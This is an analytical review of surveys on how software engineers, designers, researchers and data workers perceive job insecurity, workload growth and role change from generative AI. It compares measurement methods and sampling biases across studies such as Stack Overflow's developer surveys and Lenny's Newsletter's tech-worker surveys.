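# Job security and changing roles among technology workers using generative AI: engineering, design, research and data compared

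## The occupations, the tools and the ways of measuring job insecurity

Generative AI, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is software that produces text, code, images or designs on request. People who build software adopted it earlier and more heavily than most other workers. Researchers have begun to survey and interview them about how they expect it to affect their jobs. Some technology workers expect their jobs to disappear, while others expect to keep them but think the work will change or become harder. A study's findings depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

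### Who does what

At a company that makes a banking app, software engineers write the program, test it, review one another's changes, release new versions and fix what breaks. Designers decide what each screen shows and how a customer moves between screens, starting with rough sketches and working up to clickable mock-ups. User researchers, whom many companies call UX researchers, use interviews, tests and surveys to study how people use the product. One of them might watch eight customers try to dispute a charge and report where they got stuck. Research scientists look for new methods, such as a better way to detect fraud, and test them in experiments.

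Data workers look after the company's records and draw conclusions from them. Data engineers build the pipelines that carry records from the app into a database, and analytics engineers turn the raw records into clean, documented tables. Data analysts answer business questions from those tables, while data scientists build statistical models, for example to predict which loans will go unpaid. The four disciplines are engineering, design, research (both user researchers and research scientists) and data. They overlap, and small companies often give one person two of these roles.

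Generative AI now does part of the work in all four occupations. Engineering has the most figures, largely because Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has run an annual survey since 2011. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a training firm's account of the same survey, adds that 58% use AI to write or improve tests and about half use it to navigate an unfamiliar codebase. Stack Overflow (2025) found similar reluctance over live systems. Among the roughly 25,000 respondents who ruled out AI for at least one task, 76%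 ruled it out for deployment and monitoring and 29% for writing code.

Designers use generative AI to turn written descriptions into images, screen layouts or working web pages. User researchers use it to transcribe and summarise interviews, sort comments into themes and draft questionnaires. Research scientists use it to search the literature and write code for experiments, and data workers use it to write database queries, clean tables and draw charts. Engineers also use it for data work. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, a quarter of the AI agent users who said what they used agents for named data and analytics. Few people in any of these groups leave the final judgment to AI. In Stack Overflow (2026), 6.6% of respondents trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions, while 48% trusted it when they could easily verify the output.

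### From chat to agents

In the first years of generative AI, engineers mostly used it for code completion and chat. In code completion, the editor proposes the next few lines as the engineer types. In chat, the engineer pastes in a question or a faulty piece of code and copies the answer back. Either way, a person carries out every step between requests. An AI agent is a generative AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps. For example, the engineer describes a fault, and the agent opens the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Stack Overflow first asked about agents in 2025, when 14% of respondents used them at work daily and 31% used them at all. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports that those shares had reached 37% and 59% by April 2026, in a smaller "pulse" survey of 1,100 people. Use of AI tools of any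 kind rose more gradually. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts it at 44% of respondents in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, and Ardan Labs gives 83% for 2026.

The last step in that series is the least certain. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which recalculates the series for professional developers from the individual answers, records two changes to the 2026 survey. Stack Overflow stopped asking whether people used AI "in your development process" and instead asked about their "role at work", with a list of tools to tick. It also dropped the question that had identified professional developers, so Our World in Data instead counted people who create code as a primary part of their job. A rise of four points could come from the new wording alone. A separate series from the research firm SlashData does show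 strong growth, with the share of professional developers who do not engage with AI in any way falling from 24% to 12% between early 2025 and early 2026.

The growth in agent use is too large to be explained by changes in question wording, and the October survey roughly confirms it. If 83% of respondents use AI and 66% of those use coding agents, then about 55% of all respondents use coding agents, close to the April figure. The April breakdown by job title deserves less weight. In that survey, 52% of software architects and 50% of senior executives used agents daily, against 40% of full-stack developers (who work on both the visible and the hidden parts of a program) and 28% of academic researchers. The percentages for architects, executives and academic researchers are consistent with groups of about thirty people each, so a few answers could change their order.

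Most users supervise their agents. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. This supervision is work that engineers did not have to do three years ago.

### Tasks, jobs and three expectations

An AI tool that can do one of a job's tasks cannot necessarily do the whole job. Roll, De Witte and Wang (2023), in *Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)*, describe a job as a set of tasks and responsibilities at a particular workplace, and an occupation, more broadly, as the profession that a person has trained in and identifies with. An engineer who leaves one bank for another changes jobs but keeps the same occupation.

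Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten engineers each spend 30% of their week writing code, and that agents halve this time. This frees 15% of the team's hours, equal to the work of one and a half engineers. No job has disappeared yet, because no one's job consisted only of writing code. The employer can now cut the team to eight or nine people. It can also keep all ten and either give them different work, such as checking what the agents produce or talking to customers, or ask for more of the same work.

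These choices correspond to the three expectations workers report. Displacement is the loss of a job, or a kind of job, because AI does its work. Redefinition means the job continues but what it consists of changes. Intensification means the employer expects more output, longer hours or a faster pace from the same worker.

Displacement, intensification and redefinition often happen together. If a company dismisses two engineers and gives their projects to the other eight, two people have been displaced and eight have had their work intensified. Displacement can also happen without a dismissal. A company that stops hiring junior analysts has removed a kind of job without anyone losing one, and a survey of its current staff would not detect the change. Redefinition often takes the form of task expansion, in which workers take on tasks that used to belong to another discipline. A designer who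 starts to ship working code has a wider role scope (the range of tasks and decisions in a job). The engineer who used to write that code may see the same change as the beginning of displacement.

### How researchers measure the fear

Psychologists, who had been studying job insecurity for decades before generative AI existed, treat it as a perception. Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, define it as the subjective sense that the future of one's job is unstable or at risk, whatever the actual risk. *The Negative Effect of Job Insecurity in the Virtuous Cycle* points out that some employees feel secure shortly before their employer lays them off, while others feel insecure in jobs they go on to keep.

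Researchers distinguish quantitative job insecurity, the fear of losing one's job, from qualitative job insecurity, the fear of losing valued parts of it. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* lists career opportunities, good working conditions and income growth among these valued parts. A designer might also value the chance to draw.

A second distinction, which applies in both cases, is between how likely people think a loss is and how much it worries them. A worker with savings and a working spouse may think a layoff likely but not worry much about it. Görgens-Ekermans and colleagues tested separate scales for perceived likelihood and worry on 1,942 workers in China, Italy, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that researchers should measure both.

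Zillman (2026), in *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*, distinguishes a data scientist's fear of losing a job from the fear that data science will disappear as a profession. A data scientist who loses only their own job can apply elsewhere. Roll and colleagues built their scale to measure the second fear, which they split into fear that the whole occupation will vanish and concern that its tasks will change significantly. In December 2020, before ChatGPT, they surveyed 1,373 UK employees, of whom 17% scored high on fear of disappearance and 45% on concern about change.

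The 45% comes from the half of the scale about redefinition, where a high score means that a person expects their occupation to be redefined, whether or not they dread it. None of the five statements in that half mentions worry, and an engineer who is looking forward to the changes would agree with "I expect that my occupation will undergo significant changes". The half about disappearance mixes expectation with worry, since some of its statements begin "I am worried" and another begins "I think".

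Answers about job and occupation insecurity overlap heavily. In the same UK data, fear for the job and fear for the occupation had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two sets of questions together explained 25% of the variation in burnout, up from 24% with the job questions alone. The job questions are therefore nearly as good for identifying who is suffering, but the distinctions matter for learning what workers think will happen, because the two halves of the scale gave such different percentages.

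Intensification fits these scales worst. It can count as a loss of good working conditions, but few of the standard questions ask about workload directly, and a scale that does may combine it with other concerns. *The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity* combines seven statements into one score, including statements about anxiety over losing the job, expecting more challenging work, and expecting the organisation to require stronger abilities. Two workers could therefore get the same total when one fears dismissal and the other expects harder work. *Profiles of job satisfaction among industrial workers* is more careful and scores the fear of replacement separately from the fear of a transformed job.

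A hypothetical case shows how much the wording of a question about job insecurity can affect the answer. A software engineer maintains the billing system of a profitable company. AI agents now write most of the code she used to write, and she has just taken out a mortgage.

| Invented question | What it measures | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that you will lose your job within a year? | Loss of her own job, as a judged probability | 5%; few colleagues understand the billing system |
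| Do you worry about losing your job? | Loss of her own job, as a feeling | Yes; with the mortgage, even 5% frightens her |
| Do you expect to lose parts of your job that you value? | Loss of valued parts, as a judgment | Yes; she liked writing code |
| Will companies employ fewer software engineers in ten years? | The whole field | Yes |
| Will your employer expect more output from you next year? | Intensification | Yes |
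| Does AI threaten your job? | Unclear | No, if she has dismissal in mind; yes, if she has the work itself in mind |

The same worker could be counted as feeling safe or as fearing AI, depending on which of her answers is reported. Answers also depend on the time horizon. Roll and colleagues ask separately about having to change occupation within one to two years and within five to ten, and a person can easily say no to the first and yes to the second. Published surveys are often less precise. Roll and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 39% of 32,500 workers believed their job would be obsolete within five years, and argue that "occupation" would have been the accurate word.

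### Who answers

A survey percentage describes only the people who answered, however well the question is worded. Stack Overflow's respondents are self-selected. According to Our World in Data, the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it.

The resulting error can run in either direction. A survey about AI tends to attract people who already use AI and care about it. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes this caveat about a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers. Stack Overflow's annual survey may have the opposite problem. In the 2026 results, 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions now that AI tools answer them, and those who have switched most completely are presumably the least likely to see the survey. Their absence may cause the results to understate fear of AI or enthusiasm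 for it.

A large sample does not remove the bias that comes from surveying volunteers. A random sample of 1,100 people would give a percentage accurate to about three points either way, but that margin applies only when everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, which is not true of volunteers. Many respondents also drop out partway through a long questionnaire. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses, but only 14,428 people, fewer than half, answered the question on their attitude to AI.

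Surveys of employees also leave out people who have already lost their jobs. Roll and colleagues sampled only people in employment, as workplace studies usually do. Suppose a company has 100 data analysts, 30 of whom fear for their jobs, and lays off 20, including 15 of the fearful. In a new survey of the remaining 80, the share who are fearful would appear to fall from 30% to 19% (15 of 80), though nobody has changed their mind. In practice, layoffs also frighten the people who stay, which pushes the figure back up, and a single percentage cannot separate the two effects.

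Some people who have lost their jobs may now be counted as self-employed. The share of Stack Overflow respondents who work alone, as freelancers or sole proprietors, rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in one year. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are helping developers to work for themselves, but a wave of layoffs could also explain the rise. If employers have cut a larger share of jobs in one discipline than in another, comparing only the people still in work will understate the difference in job security between the two.

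## Surveys that question several disciplines at once

A fair comparison of job fears across disciplines needs one questionnaire that people from every discipline answer at about the same time. Separate surveys of programmers and designers differ in wording, date and audience, so they cannot show which group fears more for its jobs. Few surveys use a shared questionnaire. The one with the most detail by discipline comes from Lenny's Newsletter, a subscription newsletter about building technology products. Its publisher, Lenny Rachitsky, runs the survey with Noam Segal, a research leader at the design-software company Figma.

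### The Lenny's Newsletter surveys

The survey has run twice. *How tech workers really feel about work right now* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2025) drew on more than 8,200 responses. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) drew on about 6,000, according to ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6,000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026). Segal gives roughly the same number in a podcast interview, published in transcript as StationLM's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026). The respondents worked in product, engineering, design, research, marketing, data and sales, according to Lenny's Podcast's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026).

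In the 2025 article, the newsletter's readers are thanked for their answers, and the 2026 respondents seem to come from the same audience. Both are self-selected samples of people who follow product news closely. The readers probably use AI more than their colleagues do, since the newsletter's top-tier subscribers get a free year of tools such as the AI code editor Cursor. Engineers who maintain old systems and never read about product strategy had little chance of taking part.

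Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of respondents who were optimistic about their careers fell from 54.8% to 48.7%, and the share with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7%. The samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain these changes, but a difference in who responded might. If unhappy readers were more likely to respond in 2026 than in 2025, both figures would have worsened even if no individual felt any different.

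The main new question in 2026 was how working with AI had shifted the way people see themselves as professionals. Respondents chose one of five answers:

| Answer | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | "I can do more, and better" | 49.0% |
| Redefined | The role is changing shape, for neither clear good nor clear ill | 27.4% |
| Destabilized | Less certain of their own standing, and of which work still belongs to them | 13.9% |
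| Diminished | Feeling less needed or less valued than before | 5.0% |
| Unchanged | AI has made no difference | 3.2% |

The responses suggest that half of those surveyed feel better off, a fifth feel worse off and most of the rest have not made up their minds. Only 18.9% chose one of the two negative answers, and more than a quarter chose "redefined", which is neutral in its wording. These results do not fit well with Segal and Rachitsky's description of a workforce splitting in two, with one half amplified by AI and the other half shaken by it.

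Answers about emotions also make the split less clear. Respondents could choose any number of emotions about AI, and they chose more than five on average. Some 77% chose at least one positive and one negative emotion. Segal and Rachitsky grouped people by their overall pattern of emotions and classed 41% as energized and 35% as conflicted, with two smaller groups classed as disoriented and resentful. The conflicted group reported having more fun than ever and being less sure than ever where their careers were going.

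### How the disciplines differ

Respondents also chose from a list of worries about AI. Overall, 22% picked losing their job to it, compared with 38% in data and analytics and 36% among researchers. The two-point gap between those groups means little, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven points if each had 300 members. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between either group and the overall figure.

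Researchers also stand out on a broader measure, anxiety about job security, which 51% of them reported, against 15% of founders. Part of that gap exists because founders are employers and can't be laid off in the usual sense. Most of these researchers are probably user researchers, since the newsletter's readers build products, so the figures are weak evidence about research scientists in laboratories.

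Designers stand out most for their fear of heavier workloads, with 61% expecting to have to do more work for the same pay, compared with 51% of all respondents. Designers and researchers together were the most likely to feel destabilized or diminished, and the least willing to recommend their field to a newcomer.

For engineers and product managers, Segal and Rachitsky give the corresponding results only in charts, without percentages in the text, but Segal describes the charts in the interview. Asked how likely they would be to recommend their role to someone entering the industry, salespeople and product managers were roughly the least negative, followed by engineers, with designers and researchers last. Segal had expected engineers to worry more about losing their jobs to AI because coding tools have improved so quickly, but they were not among the most worried. Results from the 2025 survey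 were similar. Engineers and founders reported much less burnout than everyone else, while designers and researchers reported the largest decline in sentiment.

The recommendation question produces a net promoter score, which runs from -100 to +100. Every discipline scored below zero in 2026, and so did founders. The score is usually the percentage of promoters (people who answer 9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage of detractors (people who answer 6 or below). If 25 designers in 100 answer 9 or 10, 40 answer 7 or 8, and 35 answer 6 or below, the score is -10, even though 65 of them gave their occupation at least 7. Segal used the measure despite running a website devoted to attacking it. The order of the disciplines is informative, but a score a little below zero does not mean that most people in a profession would advise others against joining it.

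AI is only one possible reason why some disciplines are gloomier than others. Data workers and designers gave their managers the worst ratings, and manager quality was the strongest predictor of burnout in the survey. Worry about layoffs was highest in companies with more than 10,000 employees. A start-up of ten people rarely employs a full-time user researcher, so researchers may be more worried partly because they are more likely to work at large companies. Segal adds that user researchers were anxious long before generative AI, because colleagues in other roles had begun to run their own studies.

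### The link between AI and optimism

Segal and Rachitsky argue that AI's effect on people's sense of themselves matters more for their outlook than anything else about their job. Their evidence is a regression that predicts people's optimism about their careers from their answers to the identity question, their role, seniority, company size and other facts. It estimates how strongly each factor is associated with optimism when the others are held fixed.

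The identity answer had a standardized coefficient of +0.39. Among people in the same kind of role, at the same level and in companies of the same size, the model predicts that someone one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) closer to the "amplified" end will be 0.39 standard deviations more optimistic. Segal and Rachitsky describe this as a stronger effect than role, level and company size combined. The coefficient for willingness to recommend the field was larger, at +0.60.

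A coefficient of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in optimism unexplained. If the identity answer were unrelated to the other factors, it would account for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared).

Segal and Rachitsky also compared groups directly, using Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. Between "amplified" and "diminished" respondents, d was about 1.55. If optimism follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen amplified person would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen diminished person about 86% of the time. For founders, d was 0.56, which corresponds to about 65%. They conclude that the AI divide is roughly three times as large as the founder effect, but this comparison exaggerates the AI divide because it compares the happiest AI group with the unhappiest, which contains only about 300 people, and leaves out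 the large undecided group in between.

Neither number shows that AI changed anyone's optimism. A designer might learn in May that her company plans to halve the design team and become pessimistic about her career. When she reaches the question about AI in June, she thinks of the layoffs and ticks "destabilized". Her answer about AI followed from her pessimism, but it would still add to the association between the two in the regression, because controlling for role, level and company size does not account for the layoff news.

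A second problem is that the two questions overlap in meaning. Feeling less essential and less valuable at work is close to being pessimistic about one's career. Feelings reported in one sitting also tend to agree, since a person in a good mood gives cheerful answers throughout. Mood doesn't change a person's role or company size, so it is unsurprising that these predict optimism less well than another attitude does. Following the same people for several years would give better evidence, because it would show whether a change in how they feel about AI comes before a change in optimism. Randomly giving some teams AI tools earlier than others would be better still.

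Based on the regression, a company trying to identify unhappy employees would learn more by asking how they feel about AI than by looking up their job titles.

### Workload

Fear of extra work was much more common in the 2026 survey than fear of losing a job to AI. Respondents worried about more work for the same pay (51%), getting stuck at an unsustainable pace (46%) and falling quality in their work (41%). Segal and Rachitsky also report that 82% say AI is making them more productive. That figure comes from respondents' own impressions of how much better AI makes them at their job. When asked to explain, many described doing more work faster without doing it better.

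In July and August 2026, the conference company Web Summit surveyed 1,455 members of its own community, including founders, investors and engineers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI workload rises for 59% in tech, Web Summit survey finds* that 59% said AI had increased their workload, 20% said it had reduced it and 20% saw little change. Engineering and product staff reported an increase most often, at 64%, compared with 63% of founders and 42% of investors. The figure was 70% for people in AI and machine-learning infrastructure, who are presumably among the heaviest users.

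The survey recorded whether people's workload rose, but not by how much. The 64% whose workload rose would include both an engineer who spends one extra hour a week checking AI output and one who now works every weekend. A European engineer who took part said workloads rose because faster production raises expectations of how much people can deliver and leaves too little time to review what the AI produces.

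Respondents were divided over what this would mean for jobs. Over the next two years, 39% expected headcount in their field to grow, 33% expected it to fall and 28% expected little change. They were more pessimistic about entry-level positions, and 42% predicted fewer of them at their company. The sample leans towards founders, who decide whom to hire and generally plan to grow, so these headcount forecasts may well be rosier than employees' would be.

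Tech Equity, a research and advocacy nonprofit in Oakland, and What We Will, a worker-led group that grew out of the Tech Workers Coalition, surveyed 373 self-identified tech workers across the United States, some of them unemployed. *AI Is Making Tech Workers 'Anxious and Overworked,' New Report Says*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reports that 78% of respondents said AI had increased stress at work, and 64% of those with jobs said it had significantly changed their workplace. Employees with more reason to worry were probably more likely to respond. The stress figure doesn't show that workloads grew, because a worker can be more stressed with the same hours, for instance when nobody has said whether the team will survive the next reorganisation.

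What We Will posted the questionnaire for its joint survey with Tech Equity with an introduction that mentions mass layoffs and says the answers "could support pro-labor legislative campaigns". People who had lost a job or wanted such laws therefore had a particular reason to respond. The survey does include unemployed people, whom surveys of current staff miss. It is useful evidence of what concerns worried workers, but it gives little indication of how common those concerns are across the industry.

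Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), an analysis of interviews with Claude users, reports much smaller numbers. About a quarter of the interviews indicated who gained from the extra productivity. Among those, most people said that they themselves gained, and only 10% said that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. This does not contradict the Web Summit result, because the interviewees had personal accounts, which people often use for their own projects, and nobody asked them directly whether their workload had gone up.

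### Does fear rise as AI takes over more of the work?

The 2026 survey found almost no linear relationship between how much of a person's job AI had taken over and how much they worried about a layoff. The correlation was only +0.05, which means that the first accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in the second. With 6,000 respondents, even a correlation this small can be statistically significant, and Segal warns in the interview that significance in such a large sample is little evidence that an effect matters.

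Layoff worry rose steadily from people who felt amplified by AI to people who felt diminished by it. In this sample, worry was related to how people felt about AI and hardly at all to how much of the work AI was doing. That is consistent with the difference between handing over tasks and losing a job. An engineer who has an agent write all her tests may be confident that her employer still needs her, while a colleague who has handed over nothing may expect a layoff because sales are falling.

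Anthropic found a clearer relationship in its December 2025 interviews with 80,508 Claude users. An AI interviewer asked each person set questions about what they wanted and did not want from AI, then adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Claude read the transcripts and inferred each person's occupation from passing remarks. It counted someone as feeling threatened if they said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or would probably do so soon. Anthropic compared the results with its measure of "observed exposure", the percentage of an occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude.

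For every ten percentage points of additional exposure, the share of people who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. If software engineers had an exposure of 60% and primary school teachers 10%, this trend would predict a share 6.5 points higher among the engineers. That difference is modest in absolute terms but large in relative terms, because few people in any occupation volunteered the fear. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned it three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter.

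The two studies probably reached different results because they sampled different people. The interviews covered many occupations, from teachers and lawyers to landscapers, whose work overlaps with Claude's abilities to very different degrees. Nearly everyone in the Lenny's Newsletter sample works at a computer in a technology company, so their exposure varies less, which weakens the correlation. The studies also measured different outcomes. People worry about layoffs for many reasons, and someone worried about a merger adds to the layoff figure even if they have no opinion about AI.

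A straight-line correlation can also miss a curved relationship. In the interviews, people whom AI had slowed down were unusually likely to feel threatened. Some of them were artists and writers who found the tools too rigid but expected them to flood the market. Among everyone else, fear increased with the speed-up they reported. In an invented example, 30% are afraid among people AI has slowed down, 10% among those who notice no change and 30% among those it has made much faster. If the groups are the same size, the correlation is zero, although fear clearly varies with speed.

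These results come from users of one company's product who agreed to an interview, and Claude may have guessed their occupations wrong. People whose comments were ambiguous, or who did not think to mention their job, could not be counted as worried.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users, about 30% of them in computing or mathematical occupations, to records of how they use Claude. People who more often gave Claude a whole task, with little involvement of their own, expected AI to take on more of their work in the coming year. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. The correlation in the newsletter's survey may be so small because some people choose to hand work to AI and feel more capable, while others have that choice made by their employer and feel replaceable.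 If both are common, their answers would largely cancel out. Enthusiasm could also explain Anthropic's result, since people who like AI are more willing to delegate to it. The estimates changed little when Anthropic allowed for how long each person had used Claude, but this is a rough measure of enthusiasm.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US workers and Anthropic staff and found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, although more than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present work by 2030. People can expect higher unemployment and still feel safe in their own jobs. Respondents to the June survey thought job loss was more likely for other people than for themselves.

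### Why the measured fear runs from 4% to 76%

Depending on the survey, the share of technology workers or AI users who fear for their jobs is very low or very high:

| Survey | What counted as fear | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Calling the loss of one's own job within 12 months likely or very likely, and giving AI as the reason | About 4% |
| The same survey | Calling that loss likely or very likely, for any reason | 10% |
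| Segal and Rachitsky | Being very or extremely worried about a layoff | 19.9% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Voicing concern about economic displacement in an open interview | About 20% |
| Segal and Rachitsky | Picking "losing my job to AI" from a list of worries | 22% |
| The same survey | Being at least moderately worried about a layoff | 41.2% |
| The same survey | Being worried about a layoff to any extent | 72% |
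| Tech Equity and What We Will, in KQED | Being concerned about AI's impact on job security | 76% of those in work |

The 4% comes from multiplying two figures. One in ten respondents thought they would probably lose their job, and 38% of those named AI as the cause in answer to an open question.

Three of the figures for layoff worry come from a single question to the same people. About 28% of respondents were not worried at all, 31% were slightly worried, 21% moderately and 20% very or extremely. Reporting only the last group gives 20%, adding the moderately worried gives 41%, and adding the slightly worried gives 72%, so the same answers can support a calm headline or an alarming one. Segal and Rachitsky give most weight to the 41%, which is a reasonable middle course but still their own choice of cut-off.

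Part of the drop from 41% to 22% is because people fear losing their jobs for reasons other than AI, such as falling sales or overhiring. The question format also contributes, because people tend to tick only the items on a list that trouble them most. Respondents could pick more than one worry, since the shares for the four reported worries add up to 160%. But a designer who is slightly worried about AI and very worried about her workload may still tick only the workload, then say on the layoff question that she is moderately worried. The survey does not separate these two effects.

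The step up to 76% looks stranger, because within one group, and at the same strength of worry, fear of losing a job to AI cannot be more common than fear of losing it for any reason. Being "concerned" is closer to slight worry than to moderate worry, and 72% of respondents to the newsletter's survey reported at least slight worry, so the choice of cut-off explains most of the difference. Two other differences could account for the remaining four points. "AI's impact on job security" can cover a colleague's job, or a weaker position when asking for a raise, as well as one's own dismissal. The Tech Equity sample was also more likely to include people with layoffs on their minds.

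The surveys also cover different time periods. Anthropic's June survey covered only the next 12 months, while *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. That average could mean that everyone sees a small risk, or that a fifth of workers are certain they will lose their jobs and the rest feel safe.

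The order of the disciplines also depends on the question. Data workers and researchers are the most likely to fear losing a job to AI, at similar rates, while designers are the most likely to expect more work for the same pay. Most of what troubles data analysts is unrelated to workload.

News coverage can mistake a difference in wording for a finding. ZDNET correctly reported that the greatest fear was more work for the same pay, but added that the uncertainty among technology professionals is "not related to potential layoffs". Four in ten of the same respondents were at least moderately worried about a layoff.

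## Surveys of software engineers

In Segal and Rachitsky's newsletter survey, engineers were not among the people most worried about losing their jobs to AI. Surveys of engineers alone (most use the word "developers") reach many more people, but it is hard to tell from them whether engineers are becoming more afraid, because the organisers keep changing the questions. Stack Overflow did ask the same question about job loss in consecutive years, but its number of respondents has fallen by more than half in two years.

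### The threat to the current job

Stack Overflow first asked "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" in 2024, according to its *Developers want more, more, more* (2024). Respondents could answer yes, no or not sure. The results below come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

| Result | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
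|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the whole survey | about 65,000 | about 49,000 | 30,903 |
| AI is not a threat to my current job | 68.3% | 63.6% | not in the highlights |
| Not sure | 19.6% | 21.3% | not in the highlights |
| AI is a threat to my current job | 12.1% | 15.0% | not in the highlights |
| Favourable to AI tools | 72% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Happy at work | 20% | 24.5% | 22.2% |

The share of respondents who saw no threat fell by almost five points between 2024 and 2025, and most of that drop was matched by a rise in the share who saw one. About 36,000 people answered in each year, so chance cannot explain the change. In 2025, people who saw no threat still outnumbered those who saw one by more than four to one.

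The 2026 highlights cover work and AI but give no result for this question, though it may still be among the 103 the company asked. The headline comparison therefore ends in 2025, when fewer than a third of respondents used AI agents.

In a later article, from October 2026, Stack Overflow wrote that the share of people concerned about AI replacing jobs was 15.0% in both 2024 and 2025, while the unconcerned share grew from 57.9% to 63.6%. The passage is about people learning to code, and its 2024 figures are for learners, but its 2025 figures match those for all respondents to the decimal. The article almost certainly compares learners in 2024 with all respondents in 2025, which makes a fall in confidence look like a rise.

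A less visible problem is that Stack Overflow's question on whether AI threatens jobs probably reached different groups in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents said they were using AI tools. Later questions on trust, complex tasks and the threat to jobs drew 37,302, 37,021 and 36,328 answers, and the numbers match about as closely for professionals and learners taken separately. This would be expected if only AI users saw those questions. In 2025, Stack Overflow moved the job question to the part of the survey about work. It drew 36,000 answers, more than the 33,662 for the question on AI use, so people who avoided AI probably answered it too.

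The change in who was asked could account for the whole drop. In 2025, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools. If 68.3% of those users still saw no threat, as in 2024, and about 46% of non-users saw none, the overall figure would be 63.6%. Non-users may worry more than users because they fear that colleagues who use AI will outpace them. Or they may worry less, perhaps because many of them think the tools write poor code, in which case fear among AI users grew by more than the published figures show.

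### Mood at work and attitudes to AI

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 33% of the 18,876 people who answered the question about happiness at work were unhappy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 45% were "complacent", the company's label for the middle group. The share who were happy fell from 2025 but was still higher than in 2024.

Unhappiness at work is also a poor measure of job insecurity. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, respondents ranked autonomy first and pay second among the contributors to their job satisfaction, and job stability and career growth with one employer sixth. The company attributed the better mood in 2025 to higher pay. It attributes the mood in 2026 to "innovation and uncertainty", a phrase too broad to show whether job insecurity was a factor.

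Attitudes to AI tools seem to have become much less favourable between 2024 and 2025 and then slightly more favourable, but the drop may also be an effect of who saw the question. The 45,873 answers in 2024 roughly match the number of people who used AI tools or planned to. In 2025 nearly everyone who answered the question on AI use also answered the one on attitudes, including the 16.2% who neither used AI nor planned to. If none of that 16.2% were favourable, 71% of the others were, almost the same as in 2024.

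The 2026 figure of 62% has the opposite problem, because it may leave out most people who don't use AI. About 17% of respondents used no AI, according to that year's adoption figures. But on a neighbouring question about trust, which drew a similar number of answers, only 74 of 14,304 people ticked "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", so most non-users are missing there. If they are also missing from the attitude question, 62% describes AI users and compares with up to 71% in 2025, a fall of up to nine points. If they were included, favourable views of AI rose slightly.

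The effect of wording is even clearer in the trust results. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents in 2026 had some trust in AI's output, and calls this a huge increase from about a third in 2025. But the 2025 survey used a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", while the 2026 survey used a list of statements, of which the most popular was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". An engineer who checks every line could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and that statement in 2026 without changing her mind.

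### A safe job in a shrinking field

Stack Overflow asks only about the current job. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners about both their role and the job market. They collected 204 responses from 38 countries between May and November 2025. Their questionnaire, piloted on five professionals, included seven agree-or-disagree statements about the long-term effects of generative AI. Of the respondents, 62% rejected the idea that AI would replace their role within five years, 21% saw a threat of complete automation, and 79% expected AI to redefine their role. However, 54% expected a smaller job market.

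The sample is small and self-selected, with about five people per country. Giray and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws thousands of new samples from the answers already collected to estimate how much the percentages might vary in a group of this size. It cannot account for the views of people who never answered. Even a random sample of 204 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true figure behind the 54% could be below half. The 62% and the 79% are far enough above half to count as majorities, at least among people like those who took part. Few other studies are available to check these results against. Of the 19 earlier questionnaires that Giray and colleagues list, four covered effects on roles, skills or the job market.

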